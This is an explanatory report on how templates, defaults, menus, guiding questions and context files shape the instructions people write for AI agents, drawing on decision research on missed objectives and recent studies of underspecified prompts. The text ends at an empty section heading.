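# How guidance given to users shapes the instructions they write for AI agents

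## What guidance do people get when they instruct an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task of many steps for a person, using software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. Gemini Spark, an agent that Google offers to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, can unsubscribe its user from newsletters, move meetings and book travel, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

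Instructions here are everything people write or select to tell an agent what to do. Few people write them from scratch. Interfaces offer templates, sample sentences, menus, suggested tasks and buttons that write the text, and any of these can change what a person asks for. Guidance here means anything in an interface that affects how users write instructions, whether or not a designer intended it to.

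### What the instructions consist of

The most visible part of a user's instructions is the one-off request, which Google calls a task. Its example is "Plan and manage my business trip to London." A Spark user can add a schedule, which sets when a task runs, such as at eight every morning or whenever an airline delays a flight. The user can also add a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions for a kind of work, such as booking travel. Spark can apply a skill automatically when it is relevant, so instructions a person wrote in March may apply to a request they make in September.

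Users can also write standing instructions that apply beyond a single request. GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, lets users save personal instructions that apply to all their conversations on GitHub's website. People who use coding agents often keep longer rules in a context file, a text file that the agent reads before it starts work. AGENTS.md is one widely supported format. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic suggests adding to this file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when users type a correction they also typed last session.

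The rest are settings, such as which tools the agent may use and which actions need approval. The software enforces permission settings regardless of the model's output. But the model uses CLAUDE.md as context, which influences its behaviour without binding it, so a line in the file that forbids deleting anything doesn't guarantee that the agent won't.

All these layers of instructions reach the agent together, and they can contradict each other. Copilot receives every relevant set, with the user's personal instructions taking priority over those of the code repository and the organisation. Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. The user doesn't necessarily write all the layers, and may well not have read them all. For example, a company can install its own CLAUDE.md on every employee's machine, and individual developers cannot exclude that file as they can others.

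### Why gaps matter more when an agent does the work

For example, a mother is planning a holiday for herself, her partner, their two children and her father, who cannot manage stairs. She opens an AI agent, finds an empty text box and asks the agent to book a week by the sea in July, somewhere the kids will like that isn't too expensive.

If she had sent this to a chatbot, it would have given her a list of resorts. If they cost too much, she would have said so and cleared up the misunderstanding in a minute. The agent has to choose a week, an airport, a price limit and a number of rooms, and each decision limits the next. If it picks the second week of July, it looks for flights, a hotel and a car for that week. By the time she checks on it, a wrong guess at the start may have affected the whole booking.

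She may not be there to check. An agent can work for hours, and Google warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before it makes a purchase, sends a message or submits a web form. At that point the mother would probably notice a hotel in the wrong country. She is less likely to notice a gap in her instructions that she had already missed, because a booking summary may give the price and date but not mention stairs.

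Programmers have the same difficulty. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) discusses the instruction "Run the tests before submitting", which leaves the agent to decide which tests to run, from which folder, and whether anything has to happen first. An agent's guess can be sensible and still wrong. Kubo, a project written in the programming language Go, has its own build command because the standard one leaves out settings that the program needs, but an experienced Go developer could easily use the standard one. The grandfather is a similar gap, because an agent could be very good at booking hotels and still not know about him.

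Kearns suggests testing each line in a context file by asking whether knowing it would change what the agent does. By that test, the request should include the grandfather and mostly leave out the family's reasons for liking the sea. Underspecification means leaving out requirements that matter, so that several conflicting behaviours all fit the instructions.

### The kinds of guidance

*Prompt Middleware* (MacNeil, Huang and colleagues, 2022), written before agents were common products, distinguishes three ways to connect an interface to a language model. With a static prompt, an expert writes the text in advance and the user sends it by pressing a button. With a template-based prompt, the interface fills in a template using the user's menu choices. With a free-form prompt, the user writes everything. Users get more control as they write more of the prompt themselves, but it takes more effort.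 Current products offer most of this range side by side, along with some kinds of guidance that don't fit neatly on it, such as an agent that asks the user questions.

In its basic sense, a template is a form with named slots or headings for the user to fill in. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) defines the version that software developers use as fixed text combined with placeholders, and likens it to a graphical interface made of words. OpenAI uses the term more broadly for its workspace agents, which colleagues build and share for repeated jobs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder can describe the job, select "Start blank" or select "Use template". The templates cover fields such as finance, sales and marketing, and each comes with built-in skills and suggested tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents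 in ChatGPT*. A builder who picks a template therefore starts with a ready-made way of doing the job and edits it.

Kearns provides a skeleton AGENTS.md with headings for the repository's layout, its commands, its special rules, the files an agent should leave alone, and the checks to run before finishing. Short comments under most headings explain what belongs there. Kearns warns against filling in a section just because the template includes it, since generic lines can make the useful ones harder to find.

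Some guidance comes as sample sentences and placeholder text. GitHub's page on personal instructions for Copilot Chat includes samples such as "Always respond in Spanish" and a request for code examples in TypeScript. It also describes a menu of common instructions that insert text with placeholders, such as {format}, for the user to replace. Copilot Chat is a chat product, but the same technique applies to agents. A sample sentence shows users what sort of thing to write, but it also shows them one particular answer.

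A default is the option that takes effect if the user changes nothing. In OpenAI's workspace agents, any action that writes to a connected app is set to "Always ask" by default, so the agent pauses for approval before it sends or deletes something. For some apps, the builder can switch this to "Never ask" or set a custom rule. In Claude Code, by contrast, new terminal sessions now start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, and a user who wants to review every action has to switch to Manual mode.

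Dials and menus let users choose a setting instead of writing an instruction. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for chat, where users choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Each choice stands for a fuller instruction. Less warmth, for example, means a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness. Anthropic has a menu for how much thinking Claude applies to a response. The recommended level for each model is labeled "Default", and the extra high level is meant for long-running coding and agent tasks. These settings are quick to use, but they cover only the qualities that the product's designers included. A user who wants warmth in messages to the children's school and none in messages to the bank still has to write that instruction.

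Some agents guide users by asking them questions. When a task allows several valid approaches, Claude can ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. For a new mobile app, it might ask whether to build one version for all phones or a separate one for each system. Claude writes both the questions and the options, and the developer whose product contains the agent only displays them and returns the user's selections. Anthropic says the preset options "won't always cover what users want" and advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts free text, so whether users can give an unlisted answer depends on the developer. Subagents, the helpers to which Claude hands parts of a job, cannot currently ask questions this way.

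Some products suggest prompts before the user types anything. Google displays recommended tasks in Spark under the heading "Trending", and users can customise them. In OpenAI's workspace agents, the person who builds an agent can write starter prompts for their colleagues.

The last kind is software that writes or rewrites the instructions. In Claude Code, the command /init has Claude analyse a codebase and draft a CLAUDE.md from the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. A newer command, /doctor prompt-audit, searches existing instruction files for contradictions and outdated lines and proposes edits, but Anthropic says no file changes until the user asks. Similar tools exist for people who do not program. In Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*, the user describes a skill in a chat and the software turns the description into a saved instruction file (this one is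 for Google's workplace assistant, and its agents cannot use it). OpenAI's agent builder turns a plain-language restriction, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, into a formal rule for the user to review. Claude Code also has a feature called auto memory, in which Claude keeps its own notes on the user's corrections and preferences and loads them at the start of later conversations.

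### The same trip through a form

Suppose the maker of the travel agent replaces the empty box with a form that has slots for budget, dates and hotel class. The mother enters 4,000 euros, 10 to 17 July and four stars. The agent no longer has to guess what "nothing too expensive" means or which week she means. But her instructions no longer mention the children, because the form has no slot for them, and they still don't mention her father. She has also asked for four stars, though she hadn't thought about hotel class until she saw the slot.

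Psychologists and economists who study decisions use the term "choice architecture" for the way somebody arranges and presents options to the person choosing. In the form, this includes which slots there are, the order of the hotel classes, and whether there is a box at the end for anything else. The empty text box has a choice architecture too, though a sparse one. It even has defaults, because when the mother doesn't mention hotel class, the agent still picks one.

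A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Preselecting four stars on the form would be a nudge if it led more people to book four-star hotels. Deleting the two-star hotels from the list would not be a nudge, because it removes an option, and neither would adding a large fee for choosing them, because it changes incentives too much.

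Framing is how a choice is worded or formatted when the underlying options stay the same. A budget slot could be for the total, 4,000 euros, or for the equivalent per person per day, about 114 euros for five people over seven days. A person might answer the two versions differently even though both describe the same budget.

That possibility is easier to understand if people form some preferences only while answering a question. These are called constructed preferences, and how the question is asked can influence them. The mother's four stars seem like a constructed preference. Her wish to spare her father the stairs does not seem like one, because she had it before she opened the app and would have kept it whatever the form looked like.

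### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Did the form improve her instructions? That depends on which of three outcomes the question is about.

One is completeness, or how much of what matters the instructions contain. Anyone can check this against a list without booking a flight, but the answer depends on whose list it is. The mother's instructions were complete by the designer's list because she filled all three slots, but incomplete by her own because they no longer mentioned the children or anyone else.

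Another is how well the agent's result, here the holiday, turns out. That depends only partly on the instructions. Spark can draw on connected apps, earlier chats and websites where the user is signed in, so an agent like that might find an old email about wheelchair assistance and book a ground-floor room that nobody requested. A full and accurate request can also end badly because the agent makes a mistake or every suitable hotel is taken.

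Complete instructions may still not match what the user wants. "Four stars" fully answers the form's question, and the agent can follow it exactly and find an excellent four-star hotel, but the mother might have been happier in a three-star guesthouse with money left over for boat trips. Nobody could tell this from the form or the booking. Somebody would have to ask her, and if her preference is constructed, the wording of that question could change her answer again. If the travel company earns more from four-star hotels, it also has a motive to include the star-rating slot and preselect an answer. This is the simplest case of steering, which is guidance that moves the content of instructions in a direction set by its designer. The company could truthfully report that its form produces more complete requests, even if customers are requesting holidays they would not otherwise have chosen.

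## What do people leave out of instructions, and what gets them to add it?

Showing that the mother's request was incomplete by her own standards would require a list of those standards, which she never wrote. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, got around this problem by asking business students to write down everything they wanted from a decision, then showing them a long list of things they might have wanted. The students had left out about half of the items they recognised as their own.

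### The master-list method

In the first of three studies, MBA students imagined that they were choosing a business school again. They listed their objectives, meaning anything they wanted to achieve through the decision, on a page with 19 blank lines. The next page had a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as a good location or a wide choice of electives. The researchers had compiled it by brainstorming and talking to earlier students.

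The students ticked every objective on the list that was relevant to them. If one of their own lines already covered a ticked objective, they wrote that line's letter beside it. The ticked objectives without a letter were the ones they had left out. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

Coverage is the share of a person's relevant objectives that they stated unprompted. With this method, it is the number of ticked objectives the person had already written down, divided by the total number ticked.

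Suppose the mother had taken the test. Her request mentioned the sea, July, the children and the price. She reads a list of 30 things people want from a holiday and ticks ten. Her request included four of them and left out six, such as step-free access for her father, so her coverage is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. If she decides that "somewhere the kids will like" also covered the pool she ticked, it rises to 50%. If the list leaves out step-free access, she ticks only nine, and the same request scores 4 ÷ 9, or 44%, because coverage depends on the list as well as on the person.

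In the first study, 62 students filled in the forms correctly. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives and had written down 6.0 of them, a coverage of 44%. Most had left out at least one of their top five, and 10% had left out the most important one. In the second study, the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking, so that people would be less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. Coverage was 46%, and 35% had left out their top-ranked objective.

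The 28 students in the third study were looking for a summer internship and had a week to think about what they wanted from it. They were encouraged to consult others and got a reminder during the week. Even so, on average they came up with only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked, which is 46% again. On a scale of importance from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had written 7.4 on average and the ones they had missed 6.8, a statistically reliable but small difference. For comparison, they gave 4.7 to an objective that only five of them had ticked, and 2.9 to one that the researchers had made up to check for careless answers.

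Stopping early does not seem to explain what the students left out. If it did, those who wrote the least should have recognised the most on the list, and Bond and colleagues found no such pattern. They also noticed that students were generous when matching their own lines to the list, so stricter matching would have made coverage even lower. One student counted a line about a multicultural group of coworkers as covering the chance to meet senior managers.

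Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about what the company should achieve, with prompts about customers, shareholders and society. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%. That percentage assumes that every executive shared all 39 objectives, but they had only agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted.

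### Thinking too narrowly and too shallowly

To find out why people miss so much, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) began *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* by asking them. Students listed what they wanted from a poster for their room, saw a list of 36 possible objectives, and explained why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said in one way or another that they had thought too narrowly, for example by getting stuck on a few aspects of the poster. Another 36% said they hadn't given the question enough thought.

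A student who thinks too narrowly about an internship might write four lines about future job offers and nothing about whether the summer will be enjoyable. That student needs prompting to consider another kind of objective. A student who thinks too shallowly might write only a line about each, and mostly needs a reason to write more.

The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted each master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had come up with. In one study, students averaged 2.60 objectives in their strongest category and 0.58 in their weakest, compared with 1.84 and 1.36 if their objectives had been evenly spread. Part of that gap comes from the method, because ranking categories by output after the fact will produce a strong one and a weak one even if the differences are due to chance.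 The numbers therefore make the case for narrow thinking look stronger than it is, although the students' own explanations also support it.

### Headings, examples, warnings and targets

Bond and colleagues then ran three experiments on ways to get people to add more. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic. They then saw five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added an average of 4.5 more. They rated the additions nearly as important as the original entries (7.3 against 7.7 on the nine-point scale). But every student saw the headings, so having a second try may have helped more than the headings did.

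In the second experiment, which had 158 usable participants, new MBA students had only one try at listing their objectives for choosing a school. They used one of three formats. One group got blank lines. Another got lines under five headings: professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs, and other. The third got four sample objectives followed by blank lines.

Students given headings listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for students given blank lines. Students given examples had 12.2, but that included the four examples they were given. The blank-line group came up with 2.24 of those four on their own, so the researchers assumed the examples group would have done the same and subtracted the other 1.76. The adjusted count of about 10.4 was not significantly higher than the blank-line group's.

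The students then saw the master list. Those given blank lines and those given headings had both missed 7.9 relevant objectives on average. Students given headings had filled more lines without covering more of the relevant objectives, and Bond and colleagues suggest that the headings led them to write more specific ones. Students given examples had missed 10.8 on average, nearly three more than the other groups.

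Based on memory research, the examples could have helped or hurt. A related cue can bring other things to mind, but seeing some items of a set can also make the rest harder to recall, an effect called part-list cueing. Bond and colleagues think part-list cueing occurred here. Their four examples were school reputation, core marketing quality, school ranking and faculty reputation. Three of those are about prestige, and a student who started with prestige could easily have kept to that theme.

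It is unclear how much harm the examples did, because Bond and colleagues do not report whether the four printed examples could count as missed. If they could, that alone would account for about 2.2 of the 2.9 extra misses, since the blank-line group got credit for thinking of about that many of the four. In this experiment, the examples did not help and may have made coverage noticeably worse.

In the third experiment, on shallow thinking, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.39 on average, and then got one of six requests to go back to the list. The simplest request was to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that research shows people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more without too much extra effort.

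| Request | Objectives added (average) | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Four out of five students who got the plain request added nothing. The warning alone raised the average number of additions from 0.55 to 2.77, and a target of nine raised it to 4.87, although few students can have reached nine. Giving students headings as well as the warning made no statistically reliable difference. Most students seem to have had more to add but didn't look for it until someone told them their list was probably only half complete.

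Students rated the objectives they added about as important as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28). However, five of the six groups had just read that the objectives people miss are as important as the ones they list, which may have influenced their ratings. The 2008 ratings are better evidence because those students had read no such claim.

Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list first, without outside help, and then try to expand it to a specific target, such as double its length. Categories can help at this stage. They suggest consulting any ready-made list last, because other people's ideas can draw attention away from one's own. In groups, they advise each member to write alone before any discussion. The experiments support parts of this sequence, mainly the second try and the warning. None of them compared seeing the master list first with seeing it last.

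### What users leave unsaid to AI agents

Programmers stated the problem and little or nothing else in 88% of the 718 first requests to coding agents examined in *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to sort the contents of the requests into types of information, such as the problem, the steps that reproduce it and the behaviour the user wants instead. Only about 5% of the requests included what turned out to be the most useful additions, which were the desired behaviour for a bug fix and the motivation for a new feature.

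A short request can still be enough. For *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people read 100 full sessions with coding agents, averaging 17 user messages each. The readers judged that in 56% of the sessions, the first instruction had left out something important that later proved necessary. They also judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from what it had already seen, such as error messages. Both judgements are easier to make in hindsight. Both research teams drew on the same public collection of sessions, SWE-chat, so their figures describe one population of programmers.

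Evidence from other kinds of work is more limited. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) draws on the logs of three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks. It reports that 45% of the 176 cases lacked scope, 37% lacked the right terminology and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with some lacking more than one. Three people are too few to support general percentages, but the missing terminology is interesting because people can't supply a term they don't know.

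*Morae* (2025) covers 616 valid commands to agents that operate software interfaces. The agents got 107 of them wrong because the user had left out details, and another 75 because several options fitted and the user hadn't expressed a preference. In a typical case, a user named two airports but no date, ticket type or travel class, and the agent left those fields empty or kept default values that someone else had chosen.

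The habit behind these gaps is older than agents. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) documented people writing prompts by trial and error, adding instructions to fix whatever went wrong. People who work this way discover a requirement only after a model has visibly violated it. The mother, for example, would discover the stairs only on arrival.

### What a missing requirement costs

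In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt included ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Scripts and language models checked the outputs, and the language models' verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

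On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out, though in 41.1% of cases they still met it at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The grandfather's stairs are harder to account for than the weather, because a model could know when a destination's rainy season is, but not about the stairs unless the user mentions them.

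A model that meets an unstated requirement today can stop meeting it after an update, even if the user's prompt stays the same. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each stood alone in a prompt, but with 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. Still, a user who includes everything on a long checklist may make the model more likely to miss the few requirements that matter.

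Kim and colleagues tested which additions help by giving agents each of 381 programming tasks with different amounts of information. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 points on average. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference on average, although programmers' bug-report forms often ask for them. For new features, explaining the motivation added 3.4 points, but less consistently. Whether the wording was casual or formal hardly mattered. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, similarly reports that missing information hurt results much more than messy wording did, and that agents tended to treat an incomplete request as complete and start building. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, so the 8-point gain may be smaller for those.

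Liu and colleagues did test stronger models, on a harder kind of gap. In their main example, customers' payments keep timing out, and the software's owner asks an agent to add a module that retries them. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying them charges people twice. The owner leaves this out of the request because they don't know it.

The researchers built 64 tasks of this type, each with five requirements that an agent could work out from the project. With complete instructions, eight leading models finished between 61% and 83% of the tasks. When the instructions covered at most two of the five requirements, success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, fell from 64% to 11%. The researchers deliberately left severe gaps in the instructions and counted a task as finished only if it met all five requirements, so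 these results don't estimate how much an ordinary vague request lowers success rates. They do show that agents can fail to infer a requirement even when the project contains the evidence for it.

More recent models have the same difficulty with everyday tasks, though omission is only part of the reason. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 users who rephrased fixed tasks in their own words. Nine agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 69% of the requirements when given the original wording and 44% when given the users' versions. In most runs that lost points, the agent had attempted something the user did mention and got it wrong. The agents could ask questions, but only 24% of the 609 they asked were about a requirement the user had left out.

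Models can do worse when users add missing details later than when the instructions are complete from the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, even though the models eventually received the same information. The models made early assumptions, answered too soon and then stuck to their answers. Those 15 models are old now, but Liu and colleagues (2026) found something comparable. When their simulated user reported a problem with delivered work, agents failed to fix it within the next two attempts in 40% of cases. In most of those cases, the same model had met the requirement when the original instructions included it. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated user reported a symptom, such as a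 double charge, while the full instructions stated the rule. Even so, it suggests that a warning like the one Bond and colleagues used would help more before the agent starts than after.

### How far the comparison with business students goes

One reason to be careful about applying the master-list results to AI agents is that reading the list may create some of the preferences people tick. A student who ticks "allows me to experience a new geographical area" may have wanted that all along and forgotten it, or may have started wanting it on reading the line. In the second case it is a constructed preference, and the student's original list left nothing out.

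Bond and colleagues considered whether students ticked extra items to look thorough, but thought it unlikely because the answers were anonymous and the students later rated the missed objectives as important. This is a fair reply to a charge of insincerity, but a sincere preference formed on the spot would also get a high rating, and could easily last the five days or so until students gave their ratings. Across the 2008 and 2010 studies, students ticked roughly half to two thirds of whichever master list they saw. Such a high share is unsurprising because the lists contained plausible objectives, but a list of 60 would probably have produced more ticks and lower coverage. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence that missing these objectives made anyone's decision worse.

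Some ticks do reflect what people already wanted, though. The mother would tick step-free access for her father's sake, but she might tick a free airport transfer only because it sounds nice. Coverage counts the two equally, and an agent that received both as plain requirements might give up a ground-floor room to get the transfer. People probably state somewhat more than half of what they already wanted. A list seems to both remind them of the rest and add new wants, but nobody has measured the proportions.

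Warning people that half their list is probably missing, or asking them for nine more objectives, doesn't suggest any particular holiday preferences. People may invent some in response, but the preferences will be their own. Headings point to certain kinds of objective, and a master list supplies the objectives themselves. So the forms of help that worked best in the 2010 experiments are also among those that give the designer the least influence over content.

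The other reason for care is that instructions don't need to cover everything. Yang and colleagues found that models met many requirements without being told to, including 65.2% of those taken from developers' existing prompts. Users can leave out an objective that the agent would satisfy anyway with little risk, at least until the next update. Kearns's test for context files, whether a line would change what the agent does, is therefore a better way to judge instructions than coverage. A master list would count "a clean hotel" and "my father cannot manage stairs" equally, though an agent would probably look for a clean hotel anyway and couldn't know about the father unless the user mentioned him.

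Users also omit things for reasons that didn't apply to the students, who were asked directly to write down everything that mattered. Someone instructing an agent may leave out a requirement because they forgot it, assume the agent will understand it, or don't know about it. The request log looks the same in all three cases. The warning from the 2010 experiment should help people who forgot, and it might persuade someone who assumed too much to spell things out. It can't help the owner of the payment software, who would need the agent to look at the records first and report what it found.

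## Do templates, checklists and guiding questions lead to better instructions?

Forms and guiding questions usually get people to say more about whatever the form covers. Whether the AI's output improves is less certain, because most of the experiments are small and several didn't assess the output. In the largest one, quality improved modestly, but the people who got the help spent more time and rated the AI as less helpful. Almost all of this research used chatbots that produce text or code on the spot, so the findings may not hold for agents.

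### Does the work come out better?

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues had 12 people from one university use a chatbot to build two web pages, an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures and a guide to alien planets. For one page, they typed into an ordinary text box. For the other, they described the project in one to three sentences and then answered multiple-choice questions in five categories: where people would use the page, its tone, its main interactions, what should stand out, and what to avoid. A language model wrote the questions to suit the project, and each had an optional box for free text. The software then turned the answers into a single prompt.

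On average, people took 15.6 minutes longer with the questions but typed about 24 fewer words when they asked for revisions. Typing 24 words takes about a minute, so on those figures the questions took much more time than they saved. The extra time could still have been worthwhile if the pages were better, but the researchers didn't assess the pages, and participants said that both methods matched their intentions about equally well. People may also have typed less because, after spending the extra time, they were readier to accept what they got.

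Eight of the 12 participants nevertheless preferred the questions, and ten said the questions made them think more carefully about what the page should contain. One participant worried about missing details when using the plain text box. But four felt the questions limited their creativity, and four complained that the questions were repetitive.

The extra 15 minutes might be easier to justify with an agent, because its mistakes can be harder to undo, but a study of web pages can't show whether the questions would prevent those mistakes.

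In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) scored the results of three kinds of prompt on summarising, explaining, planning and coding tasks, using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Short, basic prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8. Prompts rewritten using a checklist (the model's role or rules, the context, and the format of the answer) averaged 7.50, and prompts that told the model to ask questions before starting averaged 6.67.

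The large gap between 5.67 and 7.50 is weak evidence about the effect of checklists. The basic holiday prompt was "Plan a vacation in Europe." The checklist version asked for seven days for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. A checklist that mentions role, context and format wouldn't remind anyone about vegetarian food, so the researchers must have thought of that themselves.

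The coding prompts are even harder to compare. The basic one asked for "code for user input", while the checklist version asked for a Python program that detects palindromes. These are different tasks, and the checklist prompts gained most on coding, where the score rose from 4.67 to 7.83. The researchers also scored the outputs themselves rather than using blind raters. The results fit the evidence that models do better when users state their requirements, but they don't show whether a checklist gets users to do so.

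*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test. 297 people in the United States each wrote two professional briefs with a chatbot's help, one for a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week and one for a company on hybrid work. For the first brief, the researchers randomly chose 153 people to receive a planning tool, which they call a scaffold. The other 144 had an ordinary chat panel beside their document.

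The scaffold appeared after the person's first request. It showed fields for the message, the reader, what the reader should take from the brief, the main objective and the scope. Once the person had filled these in, it generated options for how to analyse the problem, how to structure the brief and which considerations to address. The options depended on the request and the person's earlier choices.

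A language model then scored all 594 briefs, with the formatting removed so that neat headings wouldn't raise the scores. Briefs written with the scaffold scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average brief written with the scaffold would score higher than about 61% of those written without it, a worthwhile but modest gain.

Human raters also preferred the scaffolded briefs in a sample of 107, and by a wider margin than the model did. However, the raters saw the briefs with formatting, and people who used the scaffold had used more headings, so layout may explain part of the difference. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely. Still, this evidence is much stronger than that from the 12 web designers.

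| | First brief, with scaffold | First brief, without | Second brief, scaffold removed | Second brief, never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent (minutes) | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled the topic about three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The recall figures are rough because they come from the 159 people who answered a follow-up survey, and the researchers gave credit for naming either of the two topics. The first two rows are more reliable. People with the scaffold spent more than ten minutes longer on the first brief and found the work harder. They also rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it. An agent's developers might well have dropped this scaffold if they had tested it by asking users whether they liked it, even though it was improving the work.

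### What lasts after the support is gone

People often move between products, so a form will help them more if they keep using some of what it taught them when they write without it. In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. For two lab sessions, 26 of the 58 student volunteers used a form and the other 32 used ChatGPT as they liked. Everyone used ordinary ChatGPT in the third session.

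The form asked students whether they wanted to understand something, write code or fix a bug. It then gave them blanks to fill in that matched their choice and combined their answers into a prompt. The researchers assessed each student's prompts for clarity, detail and whether the student was trying to understand the material. They also graded the students' work and knowledge.

In the second session, students with the form sent a larger share of clear requests for code than the other group did. This difference disappeared in the third session, when they no longer had the form. The two groups performed about equally well on the programming tasks and on the tests of what they had learned, whether or not the form was available.

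Even the improvement in the second session may be a fluke. The researchers report six comparisons of this kind across the two sessions, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.036). If the form had no effect, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Students with the form also wrote more of their prompts themselves and pasted in less, which adds a little support, but that result was only just significant too.

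Among students with the form, 46% sent the chatbot three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the others. Brender and colleagues call this disengagement. It could also mean that better prompts needed fewer follow-ups, but the students' comments suggest that many didn't want the form. Asked what they would like to use in future, 60% chose only ChatGPT and 12% only the form. The most common reason students gave for preferring ChatGPT was that the form added nothing.

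The scaffold experiment was more encouraging. When Kewenig and colleagues removed the scaffold for the second brief, people who had used it still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the others. They also wrote better prompts, scoring 14.4 out of 39 for clear goals and for dividing the task into parts, compared with 11.1 for those who hadn't used it. Neither score is high, partly because 40% of all participants pasted in the assignment's wording and got zero for it.

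These results don't necessarily conflict, because the robotics course could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in the scaffold experiment. The two groups' prompts in the scaffold experiment differed by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. With 26 students in one group and 32 in the other, the robotics course had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The other difference is timing. People wrote the second brief in the same sitting as the first, for a very similar task, so they could repeat what they had just done. The robotics students had to carry the habit into a separate lab session on a different algorithm, and they already had their own ways of using ChatGPT. A form's influence probably lasts at least until the next similar task, but neither experiment shows that it lasts for weeks.

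Training is meant to teach a lasting skill. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024), Ma, Peng and colleagues randomly assigned 30 novices to one of two courses. One taught them to write clear and complete requirements, using practice tasks and feedback from a language model. The other was conventional prompt-engineering training, which tends to emphasise techniques such as giving the model a role to play. Performance improved by 20% in the requirements group and by 1% in the conventional group.

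That is a large difference, but it comes from a few people who were tested at the end of the training. It shows that novices can learn to state requirements, not how long they keep doing so. The study also compared two kinds of training and had no group that used a form. People who have learned to think about requirements can do so for a holiday, a spreadsheet or a wedding, while a form covers one kind of task. However, someone who just wants to plan a holiday won't take a course first.

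Combining a form with an explanation may work better than either alone. Brender and colleagues suggest explaining to students why certain prompts help, because a form that only makes them fill in blanks can seem like a pointless obstacle. The students who disliked the form had no particular reason to think it would help them.

### Longer prompts and better prompts

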